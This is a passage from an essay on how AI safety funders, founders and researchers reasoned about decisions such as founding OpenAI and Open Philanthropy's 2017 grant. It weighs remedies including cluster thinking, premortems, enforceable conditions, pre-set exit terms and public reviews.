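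A cluster thinker, who weighs several perspectives, would probably have made these decisions on different terms. The perspectives against each decision mostly concern control, influence and promises, and ordinary business has plenty of examples of these. A cluster thinker didn't need a theory of AI to ask Google for legally enforceable assurances. Ordinary experience is much less useful for judging whether a new laboratory would speed up the whole field. On that question, a cluster thinker would have relied on expert opinion, which was badly wrong about the pace of progress.

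Karnofsky's own record also counts against the remedy, because understanding the problem didn't protect him from it. He explained the danger of relying on one chain of reasoning in a 2014 essay, and three years later he led the organisation that recommended the OpenAI grant. The published case for the grant listed several benefits besides influence, so it didn't rest purely on one argument. Perhaps he applied cluster thinking and it gave a poor answer, or perhaps he treated the grant as one of the novel bets his essay allows.

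Karnofsky wrote in his essay that he had at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, because they looked like naive chains of logic. One was the case for worrying about particular global catastrophes. Having been too slow to accept that argument, he may have been more willing to act on the next one.

### What cluster thinking can hide

Readers of the 2014 essay raised problems that apply directly to the grant. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman nine years later, pointed out that cluster thinking looks much like rationalisation. Someone who rationalises also answers each refuted argument with another. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, worried about doing this himself. If he had ten arguments for a view and someone refuted one, he could always say he had nine left. Karnofsky accepted that the two are hard to tell apart and said he often mistook each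 for the other.

When its influence over OpenAI faded, Open Philanthropy could still point to the other benefits it had listed, what it had learned and the people it had met. Those may have been real reasons for the grant in 2017, but it is hard to tell, because they would look the same if they had been listed only to make the case seem stronger. Beckstead's answer was to re-examine the remaining arguments whenever one fails, which here would have meant asking in 2019 whether the other benefits alone justified the grant.

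Beckstead also asked Karnofsky to imagine a choice in which several everyday considerations favored an action, but an uncertain argument suggested it could cause a nuclear meltdown. He wanted a method in which the risk of a meltdown would outweigh the other considerations. Cluster thinking limits the weight of uncertain arguments, including warnings. Scott Alexander's 2015 essay about OpenAI was an uncertain argument about a catastrophe, so a cluster thinker would have limited its weight as well as the weight of the founders' hopes.

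In the comments, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the race model, suggested a different fault. He thought extreme conclusions often come from exploring the largest possible gains for one option but not for its alternatives. OpenAI's founders did something similar when they compared the best version of their laboratory, open and public-spirited, with the worst version of Google. To compare the two fairly, they would also have had to ask what OpenAI might become if it went wrong, and what Google might do if people who cared about safety worked there instead.

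Owen Cotton-Barratt recommended another use for multiple perspectives. He wrote that very different answers from several models are a reason to go back and check each model's assumptions. Cluster thinking doesn't have to produce the final verdict for this use. OpenAI's founders would have learned from the disagreement between "competition is good" and "races make people careless" that they hadn't yet worked out what Google would do.

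### What safety experts called mistakes in 2024

The people who work on AI safety had begun to list their field's mistakes before the events of 2025 and 2026. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, summarised interviews with 17 experts that took place between March 2023 and February 2024. The most common complaints were these:

- Nine said that the field relied too much on theoretical arguments.
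- Eight said that it was too insular.
- Six criticised how it communicated with the wider world.
- Five thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing.
- Four thought that many people in the field adopted the views of a few leaders instead of thinking for themselves.

The counts are minimums, because not every interview covered every topic. The sample also wasn't representative. Several interviewees criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older safety group linked with Eliezer Yudkowsky, but none of the MIRI staff McLean approached were available.

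Alex Turner, then at DeepMind, came closest to the problem of hidden premises when he said that people underestimated the "conjunctive burden" of long, abstract arguments, meaning that every step has to hold at once. Daniel Filan criticized the laboratories by comparing them to oil companies. If people worried about climate change had founded the three largest oil companies, he said, you might think that something had gone wrong. Jamie Bernardi disagreed in part, because OpenAI's wide release of ChatGPT had made governments pay attention to AI.

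Cluster thinking works only if the perspectives are independent, so the complaint about deference matters here. One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, thought many people were deferring without realising it. A funder who consulted ten such people might count ten independent opinions in favour of a grant when they were all repeating the same one.

The experts' most common criticism, that the field relied too much on theory, also shows how a correction can go wrong. The natural remedy was more practical work with real AI systems. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical work, saying that good models to experiment on hadn't existed, but agreed that practical research was now better. Richard Ngo, who was among the 17, later traced much of the damage to practical work of this kind, in which safety researchers scaled up language models and trained them on human feedback. Both criticisms can be right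 about different years, but someone who tried in 2018 to avoid the mistake that nine experts named would have been drawn towards the one Ngo describes.

### Three explanations from 2026

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that people act on whichever arguments about consequences suit their incentives. There are so many ways the future could go, or the past could have gone if somebody had held back, that a clever person can nearly always find a scenario in which their preferred job does good. He says the pull of money, prestige and closeness to power was a large part of why he himself joined OpenAI. He also blames the community, whose members gave powerful people the benefit of the doubt and were afraid to criticise them in public.

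Although his tone suggests a stronger claim, he says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because judging that would take the kind of large-scale reasoning about consequences that he distrusts. But he is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend should not have great power.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks the errors have a deeper cause than recent compromises: people are very bad at strategy and philosophy, even those with little to gain. His main example is MIRI, which he says planned for years to have a small team, perhaps with a single philosopher, build an AI that would improve itself and stay friendly. If Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016 instead of funding OpenAI a year later, the money would have supported that plan.

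Ngo answered that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully", because its first step was to develop a theory and little was lost when that didn't work. He also doubted that MIRI still held the plan in 2016. To argue that it did, Dai cited what MIRI had said around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction and a former employee's recollection. Ngo also objected that an argument about human fallibility can be used against anything. Dai replied that his general scepticism had led him to look for specific errors, to criticise MIRI's plan when most of his peers supported it, and to turn down a chance to invest in Anthropic when few others did.

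Other readers thought the safety community never had the power to do much else. One pointed out that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe, especially when models were weak, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to tempt some people to race for it. Another reviewed six internal struggles at OpenAI and judged that the safety-minded side had won only two, Musk's departure and the defeat of the plan to end nonprofit control. If winning such a fight takes half of a laboratory's staff and only 5% share the concern, recruiting makes more sense than a public protest, which would achieve little.

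The explanation about power fits ordinary researchers better than it fits the people who made the four decisions. Musk could have kept his money, Hassabis had other bidders, and Open Philanthropy could have declined to make the grant. The explanation may fit Paul Christiano, who, according to Ngo, opposed scaling up language models inside OpenAI and didn't prevail. But Ngo also found no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there, as Ngo's own explanation predicts.

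Checking whether mistakes benefited the people who made them could distinguish Ngo's view from Dai's. The decisions to found, fund or join a leading laboratory all brought the people involved more money, standing or access, as Ngo would expect. MIRI's plan brought it much less, which supports Dai, although the hope of saving the world with a small team is appealing in itself. Mistakes that lose people money or influence also leave fewer traces, which biases the evidence towards Ngo's view.

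If Ngo is right, cluster thinking could make things worse, because a person who doesn't have to state how much weight each consideration gets has even more room to reach the convenient answer. If Dai is right, it helps a little, since several poor judgements may partly cancel out, but small, reversible bets would help more. If the community lacked power, the method of reasoning hardly mattered.

### Imagining failure in advance

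In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. It targets hidden premises because explaining the failure requires people to think of steps missing from the plan, whereas asking whether a plan could fail tends to make them check the steps they have written.

The evidence for premortems is encouraging but limited. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people produced more reasons for an event when they were told that it had certainly happened. The study counted reasons without checking whether they were correct, though advocates often cite it as proof that premortems make predictions more accurate. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins gave 178 people the same plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more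 than listing its advantages and disadvantages did, but this doesn't show that premortems lead to better choices.

In 2015, OpenAI's founders could have spent an afternoon imagining that ten years later their laboratory had become a company racing Google, and explaining how that happened. Their answers would naturally have included running out of money, a quarrel between the two co-chairs and a bidding war for staff, all of which happened within about two years. They probably would not have thought of Microsoft's offer to hire the whole staff over a weekend. At Anthropic the exercise might have changed nothing, because its founders already knew about the danger of provoking rivals and accepted it.

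### Conditions that outsiders can enforce

In this history, the best support for enforceable conditions is that the attorneys general won terms from OpenAI in 2025, while DeepMind's ethics board and Anthropic's promise to pause, neither of which had an outside enforcer, lapsed. These are only a few cases, and the 2025 terms are recent.

In a trial in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who did not. Companies differ from individuals, but both results are probably relevant. Binding terms help somewhat, and most people who say they want to change will not sign them.

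Open Philanthropy could also have set a modest condition, such as asking OpenAI to tell its donors before changing its legal structure and to publish the reasons.

Who can enforce a condition matters as much as whether anyone can. The obvious remedy for Musk, a contract letting him block OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure, would have given him a veto when his co-founders feared he wanted absolute control of AGI. He could have traded his consent for the majority stake he asked for in 2017. The attorneys general had no stake of their own to bargain for. A condition written in 2015 could also have been a bad one. A strict ban on outside investment, for example, might have ended OpenAI's part in frontier research, though some readers would count that as a benefit.

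### Exit terms fixed beforehand

People tend to spend more on a failing project if they chose it themselves. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students who had picked a losing investment gave it more money than students who had inherited the choice. Staw and Itamar Simonson found in 1992 that people put less into a losing course of action when they had set minimum targets in advance.

The option to leave early raises the value of the bet from the start of this section. With four independent premises, each 80% likely to be true, the bet was worth −1.8. If one premise is settled early and the decision-maker can leave when it proves false, losing 2 instead of 10, the value rises to −0.2. Where the need for capital links the premises, leaving as soon as that need appears raises the value from +2.3 to +4.2. An exit is more useful when the premises share a cause, because one warning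 sign applies to all of them.

The calculation assumes the harm stops when the decision-maker leaves, which is true of a bad investment but often false of a laboratory. Musk limited his own losses by leaving OpenAI, but the laboratory carried on. A founder worried about the effect on the world therefore needs terms that bind the organisation, such as a rule that it must close, merge or stop training larger models under specified conditions. OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival and Anthropic's promise to pause were terms of this kind, but each company decided for itself whether its conditions had been met.

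Funders are better placed to change course, because a grant can end without anybody's consent. Open Philanthropy planned a review, but only for when the money ran out. It could have named events that would trigger an earlier review, such as a change in OpenAI's legal structure or an investment larger than the grant. Both happened in 2019, while Open Philanthropy was still paying the grant and Karnofsky was still on OpenAI's board.

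### Public reasons and public reviews

Ngo's own remedies depend more on individual conduct than on contracts. He wants people to choose as if on behalf of everyone in a similar position, which would rule out founding a laboratory merely because you trust yourself more than the existing laboratories. He also wants them to give up money or power sometimes, to state publicly the beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit when those beliefs prove false.

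Anthropic's record offers a small test of what public statements achieve. When the company withdrew its published promise to pause, it had to answer critics who could quote the original words. Its early intention to stay behind the frontier, which it seems never to have published, lapsed without any announcement. Publishing the promise did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing it, but it let outsiders see the change and decide how far to trust the company afterwards.

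These remedies put the people who adopt them at a disadvantage. A researcher replying to *What just happened?* said that in early 2023 his group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem. For safety reasons, the group wrote nothing about these ideas, and it later had trouble raising money and keeping staff. He said that nobody gets credit for steps they don't take. He also doubted that most people can keep doing this, because their beliefs gradually shift until the rewarding choice looks harmless. Other readers objected that this was a reason to watch for the shift, and that people who fear for their lives should find the choice easier than he suggested.

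People also disagree about how to review a decision that has gone wrong. In an earlier argument about the OpenAI grant, one participant wanted the people responsible kept away from decisions about AI safety. Another thought this would make everyone hide what they knew, and pointed to software teams that write up their failures without blaming anyone so that staff will speak freely. A third replied that such reviews work inside a company, where a manager can order one and see the records, but that nobody can order an influential funder to take part. A funder can still commit, before it makes a grant, to publish an outsider's review on a fixed date.
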